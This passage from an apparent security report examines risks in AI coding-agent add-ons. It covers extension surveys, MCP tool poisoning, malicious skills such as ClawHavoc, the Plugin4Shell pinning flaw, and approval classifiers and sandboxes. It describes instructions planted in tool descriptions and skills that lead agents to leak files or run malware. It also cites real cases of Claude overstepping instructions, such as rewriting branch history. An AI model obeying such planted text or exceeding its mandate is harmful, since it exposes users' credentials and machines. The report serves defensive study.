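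However, each of the 21 attacks required a developer to open a hostile project and turn off Restricted Mode, VS Code's limited mode for untrusted folders. Lin and colleagues told every affected extension's developer about the flaws. Six confirmed them, and three of those six released fixes.

### What the 5.6% contains

The 5.6% figure comes from *Developers Are Victims Too*, which analyzed 52,880 VS Code extensions collected between July and October 2023. The researchers submitted the extensions to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and searched them for libraries with known flaws and risky code patterns. They also ran 2,698 of the extensions in a modified copy of VS Code that recorded their actions and network traffic.

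The researchers flagged 2,969 extensions (5.61%) as having "suspicious behavior", most of them because of a library they contained.

| Reason for flagging the extension | Extensions |
|---|---|
| It contains a library with a known vulnerability | 2,620 |
| It sends source code over the internet | 108 |
| It weakens security, for example by turning off checks on encrypted connections | 69 |
| It tracks the developer or shares other data | 64 |
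| It misuses the marketplace, for example by duplicating another extension | 42 |
| At least four antivirus engines identify it as harmful | 26 |
| It hides some of its operations | 18 |
| It opens files that hold SSH keys or cloud credentials | 14 |
| It contacts an internet address that at least four engines identify as harmful | 8 |

The first row makes up 88% of the total. A flaw in a library is dangerous only if an attacker can reach it through the extension, and the researchers did not test this for each extension. They showed that a malicious extension could load vulnerable libraries from another extension's folder and exploit them, but it would gain little because it already has the developer's permissions.

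Without the first row, 349 extensions remain, or 0.66%. Some of those were probably doing what their users wanted. Of the 108 that sent source code elsewhere, 78 sent it to a language model, as an AI assistant normally must. The criticism of 27 of these is better justified, because they gave users little information about who received the code.

Twenty-six extensions, about one in 2,000, were each flagged by at least four antivirus engines, which is the closest figure to a count of malicious extensions. The researchers chose the four-engine threshold to reduce false alarms. With a threshold of one engine, the count would have been 835. Neither figure is a confirmed count, because antivirus engines can flag harmless extensions and miss new malware.

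The paper's totals are inconsistent. The figure of 2,969 is the sum of the rows, so any extension with two problems is counted twice. The installs in the breakdown add up to 61 million, but the discussion gives 613 million, and another passage gives 152 million for the extensions with vulnerable libraries alone.

Even the share of extensions found to have vulnerable libraries varies with the method. Lin and colleagues could obtain full dependency information, including the packages that other packages required, for 15,185 extensions. Of those, 63.9% included a package with a critical security warning. *Developers Are Victims Too* used a different scanner and found known flaws in only 5.0% of its extensions. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) reports that extensions also contain third-party code that their manifests do not list, so scanners that rely on manifests miss that code.

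Most of the flagged extensions only contained a library with a known flaw, but later papers have repeated the 5.6% figure without that breakdown. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), for example, cites it as the share of extensions "with suspicious behavior". A reader could easily conclude from this that one extension in 18 spies on its users.

### Credentials that other extensions can read

Any VS Code extension can read the settings of the others. In *Protect Your Secrets*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li (2024) measured how often this and similar weaknesses exposed passwords, access tokens and API keys. They downloaded the marketplace's extensions in September 2023 and kept the 27,261 that contained source code and had at least 10 installs. They assumed the attack came from a malicious extension that the developer had installed alongside a legitimate one.

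They found 2,325 extensions, or 8.5%, that could expose credentials in at least one of three ways:

- 1,599 kept them in settings or other storage that any extension can read.
- 620 asked the user to enter them in an input box. Developers usually paste long keys, and any extension can read the clipboard.
- 724 had commands for managing them that another extension could trigger or imitate, for example to make the user enter a key again in a fake box.

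Input boxes for keys are weak evidence of a mistake by the extension's publisher, because the clipboard would expose a key wherever the developer meant to paste it. Storing a key in readable settings is a clearer mistake, because VS Code offers protected storage for secrets.

The researchers labelled nearly 17,000 pieces of data from 500 extensions by hand and trained a language model on them to find credentials automatically. In tests on extensions it had not seen, the model found 93% of the credential-related items. Roughly nine in ten of its flags were correct, and the rest were harmless items.

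The researchers did not measure how many of the 2,325 extensions an attacker could exploit in practice. They uploaded several malicious extensions of their own, which passed Microsoft's checks, and promptly removed them. When they emailed the affected developers, 438 opened the message, 15 promised a fix, and two said the finding was a false alarm.

AI assistants did much worse than average: of the 179 that the researchers identified by keyword, 97 (54.2%) could expose credentials. In 71 cases the credentials were in the settings. Many assistants need a key for a paid model service, whereas a code formatter usually has no key to expose, so the higher rate does not show that the makers of AI assistants are more careless than other publishers. It does mean that users of these assistants have a greater chance of having a key exposed.

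Attackers have used two of these weaknesses. *JavaSith* (Cohen, 2025) describes malicious extensions that the security company ReversingLabs discovered. One read the user's OpenAI key from a setting in EasyCode, a ChatGPT extension with 331,000 installs, and sent the key to the attacker through Discord. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li had used the same setting to illustrate the problem. Another malicious extension sent the attacker whatever the developer copied to the clipboard.

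### Control of updates

Publishers use access tokens to release new versions of their extensions, and anyone who obtains such a token can do the same. In October 2025, *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reported that publishers had left more than 550 secrets in more than 500 extensions, where anyone who unpacked the files could read them. Wiz had checked that each secret was valid.

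Over 100 of these secrets were tokens for releasing updates on Microsoft's marketplace, and over 30 were tokens for Open VSX. Wiz estimated that an attacker could have used them to send malware to 150,000 installs. These are confirmed vulnerabilities in how publishers protected their accounts, not in what their extensions did. Wiz did not say how many extensions it had scanned, so the count cannot be turned into a rate.

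Many of the exposed installs were of colour themes. UntrustIDE's rules have nothing to analyse in a theme without code, but the theme's next version could contain malware. A survey that finds an extension harmless is therefore little evidence that an update VS Code may install later will be safe.

During 2025, Wiz saw more secrets leak through files for AI tools, including MCP settings and Cursor rules, which publishers had presumably packed into their extensions by accident. Microsoft revoked every leaked token for its own marketplace and began to block new extensions that contain secrets, so the problem should have shrunk since the count.

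The Next Web's *Bloom Security’s Extension Resurrection research exposes a blind spot in developer security* reports that 677 of 4,179 extension packs for VS Code (16%) and 94 of 321 on Open VSX (29%) named an extension that did not exist. A pack installs a group of extensions together, so an attacker could have registered the missing name and the pack would have installed the attacker's extension. Both marketplaces added protections after Bloom Security reported the problem to them.

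### Confirmed malware

Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (June 2025) reported that the company had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code so far that year and removed 110. The number removed equals about 0.17% of the 66,053 extensions on the marketplace in November 2024.

The percentage is only a rough indication of scale because it compares several months of removals with the number of extensions on a single day, and many malicious extensions do not stay online for long. Microsoft's reviewers also rely on automatic scans and user reports, so they may never examine malware that neither has flagged.

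Until recently, outside researchers had little chance to study the removed extensions because the files were no longer available. *VSMEx*, a dataset prepared for an academic conference in June 2026, contains copies of extensions that Microsoft has identified as malicious. It should help people test malware detectors, but it cannot be used to measure how much malware Microsoft misses.

### Twenty extensions chosen at random

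Suppose a developer installs 20 extensions at random. If a share *p* of all extensions has a given problem, the chance that at least one of the 20 has it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. The next table applies this formula to the surveys' results.

| What the researchers counted | Share of extensions | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible exposure of credentials (*Protect Your Secrets*) | 2,325 of 27,261 (8.5%) | 83% |
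| Any suspicious behaviour (*Developers Are Victims Too*) | 2,969 of 52,880 (5.6%) | 68% |
| Suspicious behaviour, leaving out vulnerable libraries | 349 of 52,880 (0.66%) | 12% |
| Confirmed code execution (*UntrustIDE*) | 21 of 25,402 (0.08%) | 1.6% |
| Warnings from at least four antivirus engines | 26 of 52,880 (0.05%) | 1.0% |

A headline writer could therefore choose between 68% and 1.6% for what sounds like the same danger. Neither is a developer's real risk.

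The 68% figure is too high as an estimate of harm, because a suspicious extension is not necessarily malicious and most of those flagged only contained a vulnerable library. The 1.6% figure leaves out flaws that the researchers did not look for or could not confirm. It also includes extensions that could be attacked, even if no attack has harmed a developer.

Developers also install some extensions far more than others, so one flaw in a popular extension matters more than many flaws in extensions that hardly anyone uses. The 27,261 extensions in *Protect Your Secrets* averaged about 70,000 installs each, for a total of 1.9 billion. UntrustIDE's 21 exploitable extensions had about 6 million installs, roughly 0.3% of that total. If the developer's 20 extensions were drawn at random from all installs, the chance of having an exploitable one would be about 6%, nearly four times the figure in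 the table. The two samples are eight months apart, so this estimate shows only the direction and rough size of the effect.

Install counts also contain errors. After malware appeared on Open VSX in October 2025, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) argued that the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of affected users, partly because bots had inflated the total.

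A developer may also end up with more extensions than they chose, because some extensions install others. *Developers Are Victims Too* found 4,317 that did so. At the time, VS Code did not ask the user to agree to each additional extension.

### What the surveys say about AI assistants

Lyu and colleagues produced the most careful count of AI extensions, although they were studying user reviews rather than security. They found 1,085 AI assistants, which made up 1.64% of Microsoft's marketplace in November 2024. They used the marketplace's own search and checked categories, tags and descriptions, which gave 1,962 candidates. Two researchers labelled 322 of these by hand, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. On the hand-labelled sample, about 96% of the extensions GPT-4o identified as AI were AI extensions, and it found about 97% of the AI extensions in the sample. The total excludes any AI extension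 that the searches missed.

AI extensions averaged 124,000 installs, compared with 57,000 for other extensions, and accounted for about 3.5% of all installs. The ten most popular had 86% of AI extension installs. An average over all 1,085 AI extensions is therefore a poor guide to what most developers use, and a careful study of those ten would cover most of the installs.

The security surveys apply to AI assistants because assistants have the same broad permissions as other extensions, they often store valuable keys, and whoever controls their updates can replace their code. Wiz's findings and the attack on EasyCode's users show that the risks from stored keys and updates are practical concerns.

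None of the surveys tested whether hostile text could make an assistant act against its user. The extension data in *UntrustIDE*, *Developers Are Victims Too* and *Protect Your Secrets* is all from 2023, when assistants mostly completed code and answered questions. Repeating *UntrustIDE* today would probably also miss the problem, because its rules classify a reply from the internet as trustworthy if it arrives over an encrypted connection from an address that the extension's publisher chose. An agent receives its commands in this kind of reply from the model provider. If a hostile README led the model to request a harmful command, the rules would still classify the reply as trustworthy.

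The AIShellJack tests gave agents hostile text, but they covered only two products and a few models. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) is closer to a marketplace survey, but it examined data theft and other malicious behaviour in AI-themed browser extensions rather than editor extensions.

The surveys do not measure the share of AI extensions in use that hostile text can direct to do something harmful under default settings. To measure this, researchers could test a sample of current AI extensions, weighted by installs, on ordinary tasks in projects that contain planted instructions. They would record what each extension did and what data left the machine, then repeat the test after major updates. The results would show whether agents can be turned against their users, which counts of vulnerable libraries and exposed keys cannot show. Estimating a developer's risk of an attack would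 also require data on how often developers encounter hostile text.

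## Tool servers, skills and plugins

An editor extension lets its publisher run code on the developer's machine. Add-ons for coding agents can do the same, but they also supply text that the model treats as guidance. Whoever controls an add-on can therefore attack through its code, its text or both.

### What each add-on contributes

An MCP server gives the agent new tools. The harness gets each tool's name, description and expected inputs from the server and passes them to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call. The server then carries out the call, often with a credential stored in its configuration. An agent connected to a company's database can therefore read customer records that were never on the developer's machine.

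Red Hat (2026) points out that the text of a skill's main file, SKILL.md, becomes part of the model's instructions. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces and found that most had no scripts. Scripts appeared in 12% to 16% of skills on GitHub and two of the marketplaces, and in 44% on ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw.

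A plugin can deliver several of these parts at once. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for packaging skills with MCP settings, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). With a shared format, publishers don't have to repeat work for each product, and an attacker wouldn't have to either. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so a plugin's contents can change without the developer doing anything.

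### Misleading descriptions and excessive permissions

In an attack called tool poisoning, a server's operator puts instructions for the model into a tool's description. For example, the description of a supposed weather tool might instruct the model to include the contents of a private file in its request to the tool. An approval prompt may show the developer the tool's name and the request, but not the instructions in the description.

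A poisoned tool description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool, because the text is already in the context. Claude Code reduces this risk by loading a tool's description only when the model requests the tool. Poisoned descriptions are hard to filter out because legitimate ones also contain instructions, such as when to use a tool, what input to give it and which other tool to call first.

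A tool with an accurate description can still do harm if its credential allows more than the task needs, as in the attack through GitHub's MCP server described earlier. A server that only answers questions about a database needs a credential that can read records but not delete them.

Skills usually get the developer's full permissions, whatever their purpose. *Agent Skills in the Wild* uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user thinks they are approving and what a skill can do. Cato CTRL, a security research team, demonstrated the gap in December 2025 with a skill called "GIF Creator". It was supposed to convert images, but once the user had approved it, it could also download and run ransomware without further approval.

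### Tools changed after approval

In August 2025 Check Point disclosed MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), a flaw in Cursor. Cursor asked developers to approve a project's MCP configuration but did not ask again if someone later changed it. According to the security vendor Canyon Road, a new command in the configuration then ran every time the developer opened the project.

A colleague with write access to a shared repository, or anyone who had stolen a colleague's account, could have used this flaw. The attack, which did not involve the model, was to add a harmless server, wait for the rest of the team to approve it and then replace its start command.

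Agent software can prevent this kind of attack by storing the exact configuration the developer approved and asking for approval again if it changes. This is harder with a remote server, because its configuration may contain only a web address, which stays the same when the operator replaces the program behind it. Red Hat notes that such a change also triggers no review or automated test.

The harness could also save the tool descriptions and warn the developer when one changes. This would expose a newly poisoned description but not a malicious result, since results are expected to differ between calls.

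### Tools that are harmless on their own

Suppose an agent has one tool that reads a company's support tickets and another that posts messages on a public forum. The agent could follow instructions in a ticket and post other customers' details on the forum. It needs both tools to do this, one to read the details and the other to publish them, and only the combination meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

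Anthropic's own MCP server for Git had a similar problem. The security company Cyata found several flaws in the server, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. An attacker who planted text where the agent would read it could combine these flaws with other MCP tools to tamper with files or run code. Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 2025.12.18, and TechRadar reported no known attacks that used them.

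Reviewing every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, plus longer chains, and the tools may come from publishers unaware of one another. A marketplace that reviews each server separately cannot know which others a developer will install, so only the developer or the agent's software can check the full set.

### Measurements of MCP servers

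An early study cited in *Agent Skills in the Wild* found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. If the 5.5% figure is accurate, a developer who picked five servers at random would have about a 25% chance of getting at least one with a poisoned description. This probably overstates the danger, because a description's wording rarely shows what its author intended. Developers also don't pick servers at random, and a few popular ones may account for most use.

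OX Security reported a broader weakness in the official kits for building MCP programs in Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. An attacker could run code on any system with a vulnerable implementation, according to Tom's Hardware. The affected software had more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 server instances. Anthropic, which created the protocol, declined to change it and called the behaviour "expected". OpenAI took a similar position when NVIDIA reported that a malicious library could write an AGENTS.md file.

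The figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate of how many servers might have the weakness, not a count of those that attackers could reach or had attacked.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace is mainly a catalogue that lists where to download each plugin, usually a Git repository. The catalogue can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version of its code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins properly.

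The agents requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Git can interpret the same text as either a commit hash or a name chosen by the repository's owner. An owner could therefore make an agent install different code and still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this weakness. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they don't match.

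AIR calls this a "zero-click" flaw because automatic updates could replace a harmless version of an installed plugin with a malicious one without any action by the victim. As with MCPoison, the attacker did not have to manipulate the model.

The next table shows how each vendor responded, according to AIR's disclosure. The last column shows what Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found on the vendors' own pages in late September.

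| Agent | Vendor's response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed on 17 June that it had fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | The list of changes mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix when AIR published | No entry describes such a check |
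| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw because it was retiring the product | Google had moved consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI, in June |

Claude Code's release notes gave developers no reason to update quickly. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and no vendor had published a security advisory, so companies that track flaws by CVE number could also have missed it. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool described a pinned plugin as immune to the kind of change AIR had demonstrated.

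The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's title refers to how many people use the four products, not how many had a plugin that an attacker could replace. The attacker first had to control the repository of a plugin the victim used. For the main version of the attack, the repository also had to be on a host that allows names in the form of a commit hash. AIR says a marketplace could block this version by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which suggests plugins already there were safe from it. That restriction would not have helped users of Gemini CLI.

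AIR sells a marketplace and filter for agent add-ons and says the flaw did not affect companies using those products. AIR's technical finding does not depend on that claim, since OpenAI publicly added the missing check.

### Taking over a skill's repository

AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier research. In one project, AIR published a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. In another, called SkillJacking, it reported that 925 skills used by 134,000 agents could be taken over through the repositories behind them.

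Holzbauer and colleagues explain how such a takeover can happen. The marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly send users to GitHub instead of storing skills themselves. If a publisher renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. Users who install the skill from the marketplace would then get the new owner's files. GitHub blocks this for repositories above a certain number of downloads, but less popular ones remain exposed.

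The researchers found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over in this way, affecting 121 skills. They reserved the account names to prevent this. Among the affected skills with download figures on Skills.sh, the median was 25 downloads and the highest was 2,032. The total number of vulnerable repositories was probably higher, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and so checked only repositories with at least five stars.

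Pinning a skill to a commit should protect its users after a takeover, because the new owner cannot change the old commit. Plugin4Shell removed that protection for plugins, which is partly why it mattered. ClawHub avoids this particular problem by storing and delivering the skills itself.

### Four surveys of skills

Saban's tests showed that agents often obey a hostile skill once they have loaded it. Vaughan cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which about 96% of attacks using 2,826 hostile skill files succeeded on Gemini CLI. Four surveys of public skills differ widely on how many are dangerous.

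| Survey | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two registries, December 2025 | Skills with malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh | Skills with at least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | Skills confirmed as deliberately abusive | 157 (0.16%) |
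| *Context Matters* | 2,887 skills that two scanners had already flagged, each paired with its repository | Cases that still looked suspicious | 15 (0.52% of those flagged) |

*Agent Skills in the Wild* searched skills for 14 patterns, grouped into prompt injection, data exfiltration, privilege escalation and supply-chain risks. It uses "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, insecure code and anything that could accidentally enable harm, because the scanner could not reliably tell these apart. A skill can count for sending data to an outside service or for not pinning the packages it uses. Among skills for security testing, 67.4% had a "vulnerability", which is unsurprising because these tools are meant to imitate attacks.

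The scanner's findings matched the researchers' own labels for 86.7% of the skills it flagged. That figure measures how well it found these patterns, not malicious skills. The researchers classed some patterns, such as hidden instructions, as strong signs of malice, and 5.2% of skills had at least one of them.

Snyk, a security company, counted malware, prompt injection and exposed secrets as critical issues. These don't all threaten the same people, since a publisher who leaves a key in a skill mainly endangers their own account. Holzbauer and colleagues report that Snyk found some kind of security flaw in 36.82% of skills. The title of Snyk's article seems to describe all of these skills as malicious, because it refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and 1,467 is 36.82% of the 3,984 skills.

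Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, tried to separate malice from mistakes by counting a skill as malicious only if it did something such as stealing credentials or running code from an outside source, and the way it was written showed deliberate abuse. One skill, described as a calculator, contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

The researchers searched the text and scripts of all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. They ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded the skill's file use and network connections. Of these skills, 762 showed warning signs. Two researchers then compared the behavior of each of the 762 with its description, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

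Most of the 157 malicious skills used one of two strategies, and those that used one were less likely to use the other. Some stole credentials with code, often downloaded from elsewhere, while others used written instructions to make the agent act against its user. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills. Without them, the rate of malicious skills would fall from about one in 630 to one in 1,400.

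Holzbauer and colleagues examined whether skills that look dangerous in isolation make sense in the context of their repositories. A skill that reads cloud credentials, for example, is less surprising in a repository for managing cloud servers. The researchers randomly sampled 2,887 cases that both a Cisco scanner and their own GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged. A language model then compared each skill with parts of its repository's code and introductory page, and 15 cases still looked suspicious.

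The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The method could also have cleared some malicious skills, because an attacker can surround a malicious skill with innocent files that match its description. As a check, two reviewers examined 18 repositories by hand and judged them all harmless. With a sample that small, the true share of malicious repositories could be as high as 15%.

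### Why the results differ a hundredfold

The rate in *Agent Skills in the Wild* is about 160 times the rate of confirmed malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Both studies used the same two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, a month apart, and shared several researchers. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, although the registries also grew quickly.

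The definition matters even among the most alarming cases. Strong signs of malice appear in 5.2% of skills, more than 30 times the rate of confirmed malice. If 5.2% of skills really were malicious, Liu, Chen and colleagues would have missed about 97% of them.

The researchers certainly missed some malicious skills. They never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act or acted only on certain machines could have gone undetected. The registries removed all 157 skills reported as malicious, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. This is weak support, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill after such a report.

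The share of skills flagged as suspicious also depends on the marketplace and the scanner. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the marketplaces themselves labelled 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the marketplaces, but scanners also disagree about the same skills. Five scanners examined 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

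The problem looks even larger when counted by repository. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills triggered at least one scanner, but 46% of repositories contained such a skill. Among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installs, the share was 61%. A repository with many skills can look more dangerous simply because it has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

### How often a scanner's warning is right

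Malicious skills are rare, so skill scanners have the same problem as detectors of poisoned rules files. The table uses a hypothetical scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It applies these rates to 98,380 skills, of which 157 are malicious.

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 149 | 4,911 | 5,060 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 93,312 | 93,320 |
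| Total | 157 | 98,223 | 98,380 |

Only 149 of the 5,060 warnings, or about 3%, are correct. For half of its warnings to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills.

The scanner is still useful. A flagged skill is about 18 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random, while an unflagged skill has about a one in 12,000 chance of being malicious. Reviewing the 5,060 flagged skills is much easier than reviewing all 98,380. But it would be a mistake to report every flagged skill as malicious, or to block them all without a further check.

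Real scans give similar results to this example. In the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 157 of the 4,287 skills flagged by the first search (3.7%) proved malicious. Running the skills raised this share considerably, to about 21% of those that then showed warning signs. The researchers also tested methods that examined a skill's files without running it, but at most 1.1% of the best method's warnings were correct.

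Requiring two scanners to agree may not prevent false alarms, because both may flag the same harmless feature. Holzbauer and colleagues rechecked skills that had failed two scans, and nearly all looked harmless in context. Their repository check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it on every flagged skill before publishing a warning.

### ClawHavoc and the shared registries

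In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers put many malicious skills on ClawHub. The skills' instructions led agents to download and run an information-stealing program. According to Trent, the program searched for SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets, and passwords saved in browsers and password stores.

ClawHavoc is evidence that criminals use skills to attack people, but not that they mainly target programmers. People use OpenClaw for tasks such as managing email, so its users may have valuable messages and accounts but no source code. A coding agent is more likely to run on a machine that holds credentials for publishing software or managing cloud servers. An attacker who steals one of these credentials can harm everyone who uses the developer's software, as the attacks on Cline and Nx Console showed.

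OpenClaw and coding agents still share much of the risk. They use the same basic skill format, so a developer could load a skill written for OpenClaw into a coding agent, where its instructions might work just as well. Snyk's sample combined ClawHub with Skills.sh, which also supplies skills for coding agents. The program used in ClawHavoc also looked for SSH keys, which are common on developers' machines.

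The surveys cover these groups unevenly. Liu, Chen and colleagues used registries where developers find skills for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, so the 157 malicious skills they found are the best evidence about coding agents, although their survey did not include ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues left ClawHub out of their repository check because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare. Their finding that most warnings were false alarms therefore does not apply to ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place.

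## Approval prompts, sandboxes and other limits

Nobody can inspect every repository, extension and skill before using it, and scanners flag far more harmless skills than malicious ones. So developers also rely on limits that apply once hostile text or code has reached the machine. Some of these limits work only if a person or a model detects the danger, while others work even if it goes undetected.

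### Approval prompts and allowlists

An approval prompt pauses the agent before a tool call until the user decides whether to allow it. In Claude Code's manual mode, a request to run the tests can produce a prompt that shows the command `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite". The user can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it for all future sessions in that repository.

An approval prompt lets a developer stop a command unrelated to the request, such as one that uploads a file. It doesn't show the code that the command will run, so a command that runs tests produces the same prompt whether or not the test files are malicious. A permanent approval also covers later sessions, when the test files may have changed.

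An allowlist names commands that the agent may run without asking, and a deny rule names commands it may not run. The agent's software enforces both, so they still apply even if hostile text has changed the model's behavior. But the rules match the text of a command, and a different command can often start the same program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Broad allow rules have the same weakness as the execution grants that Kapner and colleagues counted. Liu and colleagues list flaws that let attackers bypass trust prompts and allowlists in several products.

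### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they read closely.

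Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code or passwords of their own at stake, so developers on their own machines may be more careful. That doesn't explain why the testers became less careful as a session went on, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

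About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a second language model, called the classifier, decides whether each risky action may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first gives a quick answer and reasons at length only if that answer is to block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

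The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool output or the agent's explanations, so a hostile README can't influence it directly. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unfamiliar address, the classifier can detect that the user never asked for this. But the classifier also can't check where the agent found a detail, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

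The table combines results from both Anthropic articles. The first three rows describe an earlier version of the classifier.

| What Anthropic or its contractors tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions | It missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | It missed 5.7% |
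| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | It missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | It missed 7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and still recommends human review for important changes to live systems.

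Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. When the main agent tries to do something its sandbox forbids, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't open the network or make more files writable.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products in July 2026 with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack worked on the three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with no restrictions, so Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's classifier, because the Claude models obeyed only 0.09% of the attacks when they ran without it. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude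 model and did not adapt them to the systems it tested.

### Workspace trust

When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code asks whether they trust it. If they decline, the editor opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits automatic tasks, debugging, some project settings and AI agents. Restricted Mode would stop an editor task like the one in the fake coding challenge and the attacks described in *UntrustIDE*.

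Workspace trust restricts what a project can make the editor do. It doesn't sandbox extensions the developer has already installed, and Microsoft's documentation warns that a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode. The protection also ends when the developer trusts the folder, which they must do before an agent can run the tests. Editors derived from VS Code may handle workspace trust differently. In September 2025, Oasis Security reported that Cursor shipped with it turned off.

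### File and network sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a running process can do, regardless of why the model started it or what the user approved. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default, with network access off. If a developer turns network access on, Codex can restrict it to chosen destinations, and the same restrictions apply to any scripts and programs that a command starts.

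Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and they need approval to contact a new internet domain. By default, they can read most of the disk, including files that hold credentials. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop.

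Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. If it restricted only files, a deceived agent could still send out any SSH key it could read. Without file limits, the agent could change files elsewhere on the machine and use them to escape the sandbox.

Even inside the project folder, sandboxed commands cannot change Claude Code's settings, Git hooks or VS Code's project settings, which blocks one way an agent could expand its own permissions. But Anthropic's list of protected project files doesn't include CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so a malicious dependency could presumably still write instructions in them. NVIDIA recommends protecting such files with separate security software.

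Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. A developer can isolate these too by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, but Anthropic cautions that data can still leak from any environment with network access.

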